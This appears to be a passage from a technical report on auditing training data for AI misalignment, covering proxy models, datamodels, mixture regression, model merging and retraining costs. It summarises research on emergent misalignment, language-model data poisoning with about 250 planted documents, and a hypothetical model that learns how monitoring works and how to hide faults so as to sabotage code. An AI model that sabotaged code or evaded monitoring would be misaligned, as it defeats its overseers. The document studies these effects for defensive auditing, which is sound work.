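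The misaligned answer's probability alone would be misleading. It falls just as much without B as without A, so a datamodel fitted to it would give the two sources equal weight. But removing B leaves the relative probability of the two answers unchanged. Both become less probable because the proxy was trained on less text about the subject.

### Familiarity and disposition

Unfortunately, probabilities that include familiarity can be the better guide in small models. Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 corpora, scoring small models by both the probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong. On five of the ten multiple-choice tests, these two measures predicted the better corpus more reliably than accuracy did at small sizes. Measures that penalise probability on wrong answers, including a margin, did about as poorly as accuracy. The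 researchers suggest that the total may reflect how much a model has read about a test's subject.

That is a reasonable shortcut for a science test, since a corpus with more science will probably produce a model that knows more science, but it is a poor one for misalignment. Tice and colleagues' model with added misaligned examples was trained on far more text about misaligned behaviour than the unfiltered model, yet showed less of it after fine-tuning.

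The margin doesn't solve the problem completely either. If a training document contains the exact wording of the misaligned answer, the margin will rise even if the model's behaviour in other situations stays the same. One check is to reword the answers. Another is to have a character in a novel say the same sentence, and compare how much its probability changes there with how much it changes when an AI assistant says it. If a data source raises the probability equally in both cases, the proxy has probably learned the sentence and not a way for an assistant to behave.

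The answers also need to match in length and style. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment has no smooth, calibrated measure, and their experiment shows how superficial features can mislead. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to cure the misalignment, even through a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

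Even a good margin is only loosely related to how often a model misbehaves. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of a three-billion-parameter model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. On ten held-out pairs of answers, the margin rose by almost the same amount in each copy: 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290. When the models wrote their own answers to 168 unrelated prompts, the financial model gave misaligned ones 34.5% of the time, compared with about 27% for the other two. All the answers in those pairs came from the medical model, which may have distorted the comparison. Still, the margin showed that each copy had changed, but not which had changed most. A datamodel fitted to margins could likewise find the sources that matter without predicting how far the rate of misbehaviour would fall if a developer removed them.

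### Toxic language

The best evidence that a small model can help comes from work on toxicity. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) looked for the training text that makes a model produce insults, threats and similar language. They first tried using the model's own toxic outputs, but these were too rare and too similar to each other. So they took toxic completions from an existing benchmark and measured the probability the model assigned to them. They then used influence functions, a kind of gradient-based attribution, to estimate which training text raised that probability.

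Removing whole documents did little to reduce toxicity. The researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens, removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Another comparison by Coalson and colleagues suggests that poor document scores were at least part of the problem, even if toxicity is also hard to remove because it comes from so many documents. Their main measure of toxicity takes the most toxic of 25 completions for each prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages over prompts. Removing documents that a toxicity classifier had flagged lowered this measure from 0.557 to 0.339, with no loss in predicting ordinary text. Removing documents can therefore work well if the method picks the right ones.

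They got much better results by scoring single tokens and subtracting each token's influence on harmless completions. They selected 2% of the tokens and penalised the model during training for predicting them, instead of deleting them. The toxicity score fell to 0.101 for the 160-million-parameter model, and from 0.585 to 0.118 for a billion-parameter model. The larger model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Selections made with the smallest model worked about as well on the larger ones. Across all combinations of models, changing the selecting model changed the toxicity score by at most 0.044.

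This shows that a small model can find text that is useful for controlling a larger one, but not that it can predict counterfactual effects, because penalising a token is a stronger intervention than leaving it out. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) adds that, in the test across model sizes, every model used the same token selections from the same corpus. It remains open whether the approach works on new text, or beats a low-compute classifier of toxic tokens once the compute used for attribution is counted.

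Toxicity is also an easy case, because producing an insult takes little ability. The untreated 160-million-parameter proxy was already almost as toxic as the billion-parameter model, with a score of 0.557 against 0.585. Deception and sabotage probably take more ability, so a small proxy is less likely to show them.

### Misalignment that spreads from narrow training

Emergent misalignment, where training on one kind of bad behaviour leads to others, is closer to what a safety auditor worries about. Haseeb and Tahir showed with three fine-tuned models that three billion parameters can be enough to produce it. The models gave misaligned answers to questions far from their training topics, even after incoherent answers were excluded. However, a model of that size is 30 times larger than a 100-million-parameter proxy, and the researchers started from a finished chat model instead of pretraining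 their own.

How large a model has to be to show the behaviour seems to depend on the training data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and separately on secure code, with two seeds each. They then compared the two versions of each model on 240 unfinished sentences about subjects such as deception, power and violence. Insecure code made only two models significantly more misaligned with both seeds, which had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Three others showed a significant effect with only one seed.

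When the researchers fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, every one became significantly more misaligned. Bigger models were still affected more, with a correlation of 0.90 between size and severity. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that medical advice is close in subject to test questions about safety and harm, whereas insecure code is only indirectly related to them.

In a search of pretraining data, proxies may respond to text that obviously resembles the behaviour, such as stories about deceptive AI, but miss text that affects it less directly. An auditor could find the obvious text with a keyword search, and needs a datamodel mainly to find the less direct kind.

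Even a large enough proxy might not show the behaviour if its training stops too early. Among models trained on insecure code, those that became misaligned did so only after learning 93% of the coding task on average.

### A small number of planted documents

Some data effects hardly depend on model size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that about 250 planted documents had a similar effect on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish, which any model can do.

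The result is encouraging for proxies, but a proxy trained on a random sample of the target's documents could still miss the effect. Proxies usually train on much less text than the target. A random twentieth of the target's documents would include only about 12 of the 250, which may be too few to produce the effect. An auditor can avoid this by including every suspect document, but must first decide which documents are suspect.

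### Effects that small models cannot show

A continuous measure helps only if the proxy has learned something from the data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) show in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that a small model can learn almost nothing from a data group that a larger one learns well. They mixed invented biographies with web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace. With the mixture fixed, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size, then rose above 60% in larger models.

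More training barely helped below that size. When biographies made up a fifth of the text, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none of them after training on each about 3,000 times. The sudden jump also appeared in the loss, so measuring probabilities would not have revealed gradual learning.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a competition for limited capacity. A model lowers its overall loss most by learning whatever saves the most loss per unit of capacity. In a small model, common patterns in web text use all of it. A larger model has already learned the most valuable patterns, so at some point a rare fact becomes the next best thing to learn. The minimum share of the training text that a fact needs therefore falls as the model grows. In their experiments it fell roughly as

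minimum share ∝ 1 / M^1.15

where M is the number of parameters. By this rule, a model with 10 billion parameters can learn facts about 200 times rarer than a 100-million-parameter proxy can.

The rule also fits the near-constant number of planted documents. If a model is ten times larger and trains on ten times as much text, the minimum share falls about 14-fold, so the minimum number of appearances falls by only about 30%. The two experiments studied very different kinds of learning, so the agreement may be partly luck.

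A small model can learn more from documents if it sees each one more often. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies, but when Gu and colleagues kept only 56% of them, so that each appeared more often, accuracy rose to about 40%. An auditor could likewise repeat suspect documents until the proxy learns from them. This would show that the documents can have an effect, but not how large that effect was at their original frequency.

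Data effects can also reverse as models grow. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) fine-tuned models on solutions to maths problems written by two stronger models. One training set contained the solutions to which the model assigned the highest probability before training, and the other contained those to which it assigned the lowest. The table shows which set gave the better score on ten tests after five passes through the data.

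| Parameters | Probable solutions better | Improbable solutions better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 billion | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 billion | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 billion | 1 | 9 | 0 |

A three-billion-parameter proxy would have led to the wrong choice of data for the eight-billion-parameter model. A short run of the eight-billion-parameter model would have led to the same mistake, because after one pass it did better with the probable solutions on nine of the ten tests. The evidence is limited, though, because the models come from different families and some had special training in mathematics, so they differ in more than size. Many of the gaps at eight billion parameters are also small, and each score is the best of 20 checkpoints.

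Dang and colleagues offer a simplified explanation in which a small model can change only in certain directions. It learns only the part of the data's lesson that lies in those directions. If the whole lesson lies outside them, training leaves the model unchanged, so no measure of its outputs can detect an effect.

### Learning in the same order at different speeds

Small and large models may still learn skills in a similar order. In *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026) trained a 70-million-parameter model on five simple reasoning skills, always giving more training to whichever skill was furthest behind its goal. They then used the same sequence to train a 12-billion-parameter model. The larger model reached all its goals in all eight runs, with 39% fewer training tokens in total than equal training on every skill.

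The researchers had to adjust the sequence because the two models moved through it at different speeds. They first trained the large model on all the skills equally for three short rounds, compared its progress with the small model's, and started the sequence from the matching point. The order mattered, since reversing it in a similar experiment with academic subjects kept only 6% of the benefit.

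Fixed mixtures transferred less reliably. As Choi and colleagues searched longer for the best mixture for a 70-million-parameter model, that model kept improving, but the large one did not improve consistently. This comparison used only three pairs of runs.

These results suggest that an audit should compare the proxy and the target at the same stage of learning rather than at the end of training. But the small model could make progress on all five skills. If a proxy never reaches the stage at which a behaviour appears, the audit cannot make this comparison.

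### When a null result counts as evidence

How much an auditor learns from a proxy that shows no effect depends on whether it would have shown one if the data mattered. Let p be the auditor's initial probability that a source affects the target model's behaviour. Let s be the probability that the proxy would respond if it does. Ignoring false alarms, the probability after a null result is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

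Suppose the probability that the large model shows the behaviour is p = 20%. If the small model had an s = 90% chance of showing the behaviour when the large model does, a null result lowers that probability to 2.4%. With s = 10%, the probability falls only to 18%. If the small model could not have shown the behaviour at all, the probability stays at 20%.

Some proxies predicted certain benchmarks well while scoring no better than chance on them, but that doesn't establish that s is high for deception. Estimating s requires a positive control, which means training proxies with and without data known to change the behaviour in a large model and checking whether their margins differ. The synthetic documents from Tice and colleagues could serve as that data. At the earlier price of $310 per proxy run, two runs with the documents and two without would cost about $1,200.

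A null result is evidence that a source does not matter if all of these hold:

- A positive control changes the proxy's behaviour, or a continuous measure of it that familiarity alone can't explain.
- The control affects the behaviour by a similar route. Small models that respond to reckless medical advice may still not respond to insecure code.
- The proxy sees the suspect documents often enough, and trains for long enough, to learn from them.
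- There are enough runs to detect the smallest effect that the auditor cares about.

If the control fails, the null result gives no information about the source, and the auditor needs a larger proxy or a different test. A 160-million-parameter model would probably pass the control for toxic language. For deception or sabotage, a proxy of that size should be considered uninformative until it passes a control.

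## What is gained and lost by pooling documents into groups?

Most single documents have effects too small for any affordable pool of runs to detect, even when the small model does show the behaviour. Researchers get around this by treating many documents as one unit. If the effects add up, the weight of a data group G is the sum of the weights of its documents:

θ_G = Σ θᵢ, over all documents i in G

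The number of runs needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so grouping N documents with equal effects cuts the number of runs by a factor of N². Suppose one document shifts the target behaviour by 0.0001σ, where σ is again the standard deviation from run to run. With α = 0.5 and z = 3, detecting that shift takes 3.6 billion runs. A thousand such documents together shift the behaviour by 0.1σ, which takes 3,600 runs to detect.

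Grouping also reduces the number of weights to estimate. A corpus of a billion documents might come from 17 sources, so a few hundred runs are enough to estimate every weight by ordinary regression, without assuming that most weights are zero. The same runs may also be enough to estimate interactions between groups, because 17 groups form only 136 pairs, compared with about 5 × 10¹⁷ for a billion documents.

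### Regression on mixtures

Developers mostly use groups to choose a mixture. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats each share xᵢ in the mixture as the probability that the next piece of training text comes from group i.

The best-known method for predicting the effect of a mixture is close to a datamodel. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, applied it to 17 sources from the Pile in four steps:

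1. Draw random mixtures. They used a Dirichlet distribution, which produces shares that sum to one, and centred it on the amount of text available from each source. They varied its settings so that some mixtures were fairly even and others came almost entirely from one or two sources.
2. Train a tiny model on each mixture. They trained 512 models with one million parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary) on a billion tokens each, and measured the loss on Pile-CC, the part of the Pile that consists of web pages.
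3. Fit a regression that predicts the loss from the shares. They tried a linear regression and LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees and can therefore capture thresholds and interactions.
4. Use the regression to score untried mixtures, average the best 100, and train the large model on the result. Scoring a million mixtures takes less than ten seconds of processor time.

They tested the predictions on new mixtures, using 256 models at each of the two smaller sizes and 64 at the largest. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses.

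| Regression | 1 million parameters | 60 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| LightGBM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The 512 tiny runs together took about 2% of the compute of a single billion-parameter run. At the chip efficiency of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs described earlier, that is about three hours on one H100, or less than $10, though models this small would use the chip less efficiently. With the same total compute, 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each.

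The task was fairly easy, however, because the mixtures ranged from almost no web text to almost all web text, and the target was the loss on web text. On average over 14 benchmarks, a billion-parameter model scored 47.3 with the mixture from the regression, 45.1 with the Pile's original mixture, and 46.8 with web text alone, so most of the improvement was available without any regression. Using tiny models also assumes that mixtures rank in the same order at every model size, which Li and colleagues' midtraining results contradict in some cases.

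Liu and colleagues also tested an extension closer to what an auditor needs, using 100 websites as the groups and training 1,000 tiny models. On 64 new mixtures at 60 million parameters, the rank correlation was 0.89 for the linear regression and 0.99 for LightGBM. Ten runs per group were therefore enough to rank mixtures of whole websites by an ordinary loss. Nobody has reported the same test for a rate of misaligned answers.

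Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *REGMIX-D*, obtained better models with 128 proxies than a fixed mixture gave with 512. They recorded each proxy's loss at several points during training, then fitted a regression that predicts the next loss from the current step, mixture and loss. With five switch points, the 128 runs give 640 training examples. The method uses the predictions to change the mixture as the large model trains. Models trained this way averaged 47.9 on 13 benchmarks when the schedule was fixed in advance, and 48.2 when it used the large model's own losses. The fixed mixture averaged 47.4.

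This result doesn't show that 128 runs can replace 512 in an audit. The 640 examples still come from only 128 mixtures, and examples from the same run share its seed noise. The two methods also do different things, since one chooses a single mixture and the other chooses a sequence. The advantage probably comes largely from changing the mixture during training rather than from better estimates of each group's effect.

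### Shares and presence

In an ordinary datamodel, including one item leaves the others free to be in or out. Shares have to sum to one, so raising one always lowers another. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, point out that statisticians have long dealt with this problem in experiments on recipes and chemical products. The simplest model for such an experiment has no constant:

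predicted output = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here βᵢ is the predicted output of a model trained only on group i, which is different from the effect of adding group i to a corpus. Suppose an auditor removes group R and fills the gap by scaling up all the other groups in proportion. If ȳ is the prediction for the full mixture, a little algebra gives

change = (ȳ − β_R) × x_R / (1 − x_R)

For example, suppose a model trained on the full mixture gives misaligned answers 8% of the time, and fiction about AI makes up 1% of the tokens, with β = 30. Removing the fiction and scaling up all the other groups in proportion changes the rate by (8 − 30) × 0.01/0.99, or about −0.22 percentage points. If the auditor instead fills the gap only with technical writing about AI, which has β = 20, the change is 0.01 × (20 − 30) = −0.1 points. So the effect of removing a group depends on what replaces it.

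Shares also don't record how many different documents the model saw. A source can keep the same share if the developer deletes half its documents and repeats the rest twice as often. A regression on shares treats both cases the same, but they could have very different effects on memorisation. An experiment that includes or excludes whole groups avoids this problem if each run trains on every included document once. But if all runs have the same length, adding a group still changes how much the model trains on the others.

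One advantage of a mixture experiment is that it can show how a source's effect depends on the amount included. An auditor could estimate the result of halving a source, whereas experiments that only include or exclude the source can't distinguish an effect that grows steadily as documents are added from one that reaches its full size after the first few.

To allow for such curves and for interactions, Mao and Du added a term βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ for every pair of groups and refitted the model to the 512 proxy runs of Liu and colleagues. The 136 pair terms improved the fit significantly, and 63 remained after an L1 penalty removed the weakest. The four largest each paired web text with one other source: scientific preprints, biomedical articles, legal opinions or computer code. In a mixture of half web text and half preprints, the pair term lowered the predicted loss by 2.62 × 0.25, or about 0.66. On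 the 64 models with a billion parameters each, adding the pair terms raised the rank correlation from 0.88 to 0.975, about the same as LightGBM's.

Mao and Du interpret the large pair terms as a sign that web text complements the other sources. A simpler explanation may be that web text has diminishing returns. Because shares sum to one, the products of the web share w with each of the other shares add up to w(1 − w). If the loss on web pages falls steeply with the first few percent of web text and then levels off, this model can represent the curve only through negative pair terms that involve web text, even if the sources don't help each other.

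### Choosing the mixtures by design

Random mixtures are not necessarily the most informative ones. The theory of experimental design offers a way to choose better ones before any training. Let Z be a table with one row for each planned mixture, containing its shares and their products. With a constant amount of noise, the average variance of the predictions is proportional to

trace[(ZᵀZ)⁻¹W]

where W averages the same products over all possible mixtures. Mao and Du searched for sets of mixtures that keep this variance low under both the simple model and the one with pairs. Under the second model, random mixtures had an average variance about 13 times higher than the designed ones.

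The practical saving was much smaller. In simulations, about 350 designed mixtures were enough to rank the billion-parameter models as well as the original 512 had. Mao and Du report a saving of about 25%, although 350 is nearly a third fewer than 512. They generated the simulated losses from their own fitted model, with noise added, and did not train any new proxies. The saving therefore depends on how well the pair terms describe training's response to data.

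That assumption is risky for an audit because the best designs consist mostly of models trained on a single group or on equal parts of two. A model trained half on patents and half on parliamentary proceedings might not converse well enough to be tested for misalignment, and its results would be weak evidence about the effect of removing 1% of a normal corpus. Designed mixtures close to the real one would be more relevant, but models trained on them would differ less in their outputs, so more runs would be needed.

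### Averaging models instead of retraining

Even with groups, each new combination normally requires another training run. Model merging avoids this by training one model per group and averaging the parameters. The average of the models trained on groups A and B stands in for a model trained on both. With n groups, n training runs are enough to simulate all 2ⁿ combinations.

Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, tested this with models of 130 million parameters. They trained one model on 42 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia, then trained copies of it for a billion tokens each on separate parts of a collection of scientific papers, divided by field and year. To check the models made by merging these copies, they trained other copies of the first model on the same parts combined.

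On nine kinds of text from outside the collection, the merged models' perplexities (a measure derived from the loss) correlated closely with those from real training, at 0.96 for pairs of parts and 0.95 for sets of three. Averaging the separate models' scores instead of merging their parameters gave correlations of only 0.82 and 0.80. Training on all 8,128 pairs of the 128 parts would have taken about 81,000 hours on an A100, whereas training the 128 separate models took about 640.

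Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, extended the idea to shares and to benchmark scores. They worked with midtraining, and divided the data into mathematics, code, example conversations and tasks, and web or other text. Starting from the same base model, they trained one expert on each group, then merged the experts with different weights:

merged model = base + α₁(expert₁ − base) + … + α₄(expert₄ − base)

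The weights sum to one and stand for the four groups' shares of the data mixture. The researchers tested about 40 merged models on benchmarks, fitted a regression to the scores, and used the best weights to set that mixture.

Across 12 real midtraining runs of an eight-billion-parameter model, the merged models' predictions had a rank correlation with the actual results of 0.92 for the overall score and 0.98 for tests of knowledge, but only 0.80 for code and 0.72 for language. With 12 runs, a correlation of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The merged models' scores differed from those of the trained models by a fairly constant amount, so they predicted the order of the mixtures better than the scores themselves.

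Training the experts took 20 billion tokens in total, compared with two trillion for ten ordinary trial runs. The eight-billion-parameter model scored 58.4 on average with the resulting mixture, and 57.9 with a mixture that the company's data team had tuned by hand. The new mixture also beat the hand-tuned one when Wang and colleagues used it for a 16-billion-parameter model. That is a modest test of transfer, because both models use only 1.4 billion parameters for each token.

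### When averaging fails

Merging works only if the experts stay close to one another. Wang and colleagues explain why with an approximation to the first part of training. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the loss on two groups at the shared starting point, and let H₁ and H₂ be the matrices of second derivatives. Let τ be the learning rate times the number of steps. For two groups in equal shares, their formulas imply

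trained parameters − merged parameters ≈ −(τ²/8) (H₁ − H₂)(g₁ − g₂)

The error arises because training on one group changes what the model learns from the other. It is zero when the two groups have the same gradient or the same curvature, and it grows with the square of training length. If a model can learn to sabotage code only by combining lessons from both groups, neither expert may learn the behaviour, and averaging them may not produce it.

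Wang and colleagues recommend training each expert for fewer than about five billion tokens, because models that train separately for much longer can settle into different solutions whose average works badly. Na and colleagues trained their models separately for at most 27 billion tokens after 42 billion tokens of shared training, and list the minimum amount of shared training as an open question. Merging is therefore more promising for data used late in training than for a whole pretraining corpus.

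The experts also need similar amounts of training. When Na and colleagues merged two models that had trained for different lengths of time, the correlation with real training fell to 0.79. It rose to 0.98 when they divided the larger fields into equal parts, trained one model on each part, and averaged the models in two steps. Very small groups are a problem for the same reason. A suspect set of 250 documents with 1,000 tokens each would need 4,000 passes to fill a billion-token run, and the expert would have memorised text that the real model might have seen once.

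The published tests also don't compare a full corpus with the same corpus minus one group, which is the comparison an auditor most needs. In each experiment, Na and colleagues compared only combinations of the same number of groups. They found it easier to identify the best combinations than the worst, but an auditor is looking for harmful ones.

### Harmful and harmless documents in one group

A group's weight shows only the net effect of its documents. Suppose a source has 1,000 stories about deceptive AI systems that each raise the rate of misaligned answers by 0.002 points, and 1,000 about honest ones that each lower it by the same amount. The source as a whole has no effect, so an audit by source would not flag it. But removing only the stories about deception would lower the rate by two points.

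The experiments of Tice and colleagues suggest that this kind of cancellation could occur in real data. Their filter removed text about AI whether the systems in it behaved well or badly, and it cut misaligned choices by 14 points. If some of the removed text had the same kind of effect as their synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, removing only the harmful part would have cut misaligned choices by more than 14 points.

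Grouping also saves fewer runs when the documents' effects cancel out. If the effects of N documents are equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum typically grows with √N instead of N, so grouping cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of N rather than N². Groups therefore work best when their documents affect the behaviour in the same direction, which sorting by source or topic doesn't guarantee.

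### Groups that replace or need each other

Groups can also interact, and a single score per group can miss this. Heidari and colleagues give an example with four groups in two pairs, where the outcome occurs only if the training data includes at least one group from each pair. For instance, groups 1 and 2 might each teach a model how monitoring works, and groups 3 and 4 might each teach it how to hide a fault in a program. The model sabotages code only if it has learned both things.

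One way to score a group is to leave it out of the full set and measure how the outcome changes. Another is to compute its Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding the group over every order in which the groups could be added. Here every group's Shapley value is 1/4. The table compares the actual change in the outcome with the sum of the scores.

| Groups removed from the full set | Actual change | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Sum of Shapley values |
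|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Testing one group at a time would suggest that none of them matters, although removing groups 1 and 2 together eliminates the behaviour. The Shapley values correctly show that all four groups contribute, but they give the same prediction for a removal that eliminates the behaviour and one that does nothing. No other fixed scores could predict all the results, because the effect of removing group 1 depends on whether group 2 is present.

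A datamodel can represent this if it allows for interactions, but the number of possible interactions grows very quickly. With 24 groups there are about 17 million combinations. The tensor network datamodels of Heidari and colleagues use a compact formula instead. One version is a sum of a few products:

g(z) = Σᵣ Πⱼ (aᵣⱼ + bᵣⱼzⱼ)

where z is the inclusion vector. A sum of R products over n groups has 2nR numbers to estimate, which is 192 for 24 groups and four products. Multiplying the brackets can produce interactions among any number of groups. Four products are enough to reproduce the example with two pairs exactly. Another version, called a tensor train, gives each group one small matrix for when it is present and another for when it is absent, and multiplies the appropriate matrices together.

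Heidari and colleagues tested these datamodels on small language models trained from scratch to follow chains of arithmetic steps. Each question required three steps, and two groups taught each step, so the groups were redundant within a step but complementary across steps. For each type of datamodel, they compared the sum of its Shapley values with its direct predictions. The table gives the rank correlation of each with actual retraining results, on subsets of four out of eight groups and three out of twelve.

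| Datamodel | Eight groups, summed scores | Eight groups, direct | Twelve groups, summed scores | Twelve groups, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| With pairs of groups | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Tensor train | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

With eight groups, allowing for interactions roughly doubled the correlation, but summing the scores lost nearly all of this gain. The simple datamodel with pairs did as well as the tensor train. With twelve groups, every datamodel ranked the subsets poorly. For any one type of question, only eight of the 220 three-group subsets teach all three steps, so most of the ranking compares subsets that lack at least one step.

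The tensor train was much better at finding the complete subsets. After 160 new subset runs, the researchers ranked all 220 subsets by the strength of their predicted interactions and computed the average precision, which is 1 if the eight complete subsets come first. The tensor train scored 0.76, a datamodel with interactions of up to three groups scored 0.32, and a linear one scored 0.06. But the datamodel with interactions of up to three groups was slightly better than the tensor train at recommending complete sets of four groups to train on. The best datamodel therefore depends on the question, and the tensor networks' advantage also varied between tasks.

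A larger version with 24 groups tested redundancy directly by removing every group that taught one of the steps. On this test, the tensor train's typical error was about half the linear datamodel's. When only one group was removed, the linear datamodel did worse than a baseline that used only the number of groups present. Removing one of several redundant groups hardly changed the results, but the linear datamodel still assigned each group a fixed effect.

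Interactions between groups can change direction during training. Heidari and colleagues divided arithmetic problems into eight groups, two for each of four lengths, and trained models on all 256 combinations of groups with three seeds. Around the time the models learned to solve the longest problems, the two groups of those problems helped more together than separately. By the end of training, either group could largely replace the other. A proxy that stops early could therefore lead an auditor to treat redundant sources as complementary.

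The researchers built most of these tasks to have strong interactions, and ordinary pretraining data may have weaker ones. The linear regression of Liu and colleagues ranked mixtures by loss fairly well. But many different documents contribute to a loss on web pages, whereas a behaviour like sabotage may need several specific abilities at once. An auditor who finds that no single group matters should also test removing similar groups together.

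### Searching by repeated splitting

Grouping documents could let an auditor search a huge corpus in stages. The auditor could divide a billion documents into 1,000 groups, find the one that matters, divide that group into 1,000 smaller ones, and do the same a third time. The groups would shrink from a million documents to 1,000 and then to one.

Suppose the corpus contains 250 decisive documents, about as many as were enough to plant a behaviour in models of very different sizes. Together they raise the rate of misaligned answers by σ, and their effects add up. Keeping the chance of any false alarm among 1,000 groups to 5% requires a z of about 4.06. With α = 0.5, the usual formula then gives 4.06² / 0.25, or about 66 runs, if all 250 documents fall in one group. The number rises steeply if they don't:

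| How the 250 documents are divided | Effect of each group | Runs needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| All in one group | σ | 66 |
| Evenly between 2 groups | 0.5σ | 260 |
| Evenly among 10 groups | 0.1σ | 6,600 |
| Each in a different group | 0.004σ | 4.1 million |

Dividing the corpus at random would scatter the decisive documents over about 220 of the 1,000 groups, and the search would fail at the first step. The auditor has to group documents by content and hope that the decisive ones are alike in a way the grouping captures.

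If the grouping works twice, the first two rounds take 66 runs each and narrow a billion documents to 1,000. Detecting the right group four times out of five would take 96 runs per round. At 1,000 tokens per document, the corpus has a trillion tokens, and training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on all of it would cost about $100,000 at the earlier rental price. First-round runs use half the text and second-round runs use almost all of it, so the 132 runs would cost about $10 million in total.

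The third round is the hardest, because it tests single documents and each has only 1/250 of the effect. Separating them would take 4.1 million runs. It would make more sense to read the remaining 1,000 documents and retrain without the suspicious ones. If a single document had caused the whole effect, the third round would also take 66 runs, and all three rounds together would take 198 runs to find it among a billion documents.

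Searching in rounds doesn't reduce the number of runs much. The auditor could instead divide the corpus into a million groups of 1,000 documents at the start and vary them all at random in one pool. The threshold would rise to z = 5.45, requiring about 119 runs at a total cost of about $6 million. Grouping helps mainly by gathering the 250 documents into one unit, and much less by reducing the number of units to test.

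The two-round search still has some advantages. In the second round, everything outside the suspect group stays in place. This matches the auditor's question more closely and removes the variation that other groups would add. Large groups also make a broad effect easier to detect. If the auditor splits a group into k equal parts and varies them independently, detecting the combined effect takes about k times as many runs, because the estimate sums k weights and their errors add up.

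Suppose instead that the cause is spread evenly over the whole corpus, with the same total effect of σ. Each of the 1,000 groups contributes 0.001σ, so the first round would take about 66 million runs. Even if the total effect were 20 times larger, that round would take about 160,000 runs. Each further split would divide the effect by 1,000 and multiply the number of runs by a million. The auditor would also have no reason to choose one group over another for the second round, since they all have the same effect.

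If the runs have a fixed length and vary the groups' shares, they provide no signal. Every group has the same β, which is also the prediction for the full mixture, so removing any group and scaling up the rest does not change the prediction.

Regrouping documents can sometimes bring together a cause that is spread across many groups. For example, if a few documents on every website show contempt for safety rules, grouping by attitude instead of by website would put those documents together. The auditor would have to suspect attitude before sorting documents by it, but could then detect an effect of σ at z = 3 with about 36 runs, half with the documents and half without.

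## What can be learned by retraining only the last stage?

Pooling documents into groups reduces the number of runs, but each run still repeats pretraining. Researchers can avoid this by saving the model at the end of pretraining and starting every run from that checkpoint. Each run then trains on a different subset of the midtraining or fine-tuning data. The regression works as before, except that the inclusion vectors cover only that data.

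*KletterMix* (2026), a study of German training text, reports five midtraining runs from the same checkpoint of OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. The researchers reset the optimiser for each run and changed only the share of tokens that came from their German dataset. Each run had a budget of 12 billion tokens and used a single machine with eight graphics processors.

### How much cheaper the runs are

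According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), OLMo 3 trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in midtraining and a related stage for long texts, and 45 billion after that. The table prices this training at about $100 per billion tokens, the cost of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs discussed earlier, because OLMo 3 is almost the same size.

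| What each run repeats | Tokens | Price per run | 500 runs | 3,600 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every stage | 6.1 trillion | $610,000 | $310 million | $2.2 billion |
| Midtraining and everything after it | 195 billion | $20,000 | $10 million | $70 million |
| Only the stages after midtraining | 45 billion | $4,500 | $2.3 million | $16 million |
| A short midtraining run | 12 billion | $1,200 | $600,000 | $4.3 million |
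| A small fine-tuning run | varies | $8 | $4,100 | $30,000 |

The last row comes from *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model more than 1,300 times. Each run took about three GPU-hours, priced here as H100-hours. The runs trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, and left the original weights frozen. At this price, a university group can afford as many runs as a datamodel needs.

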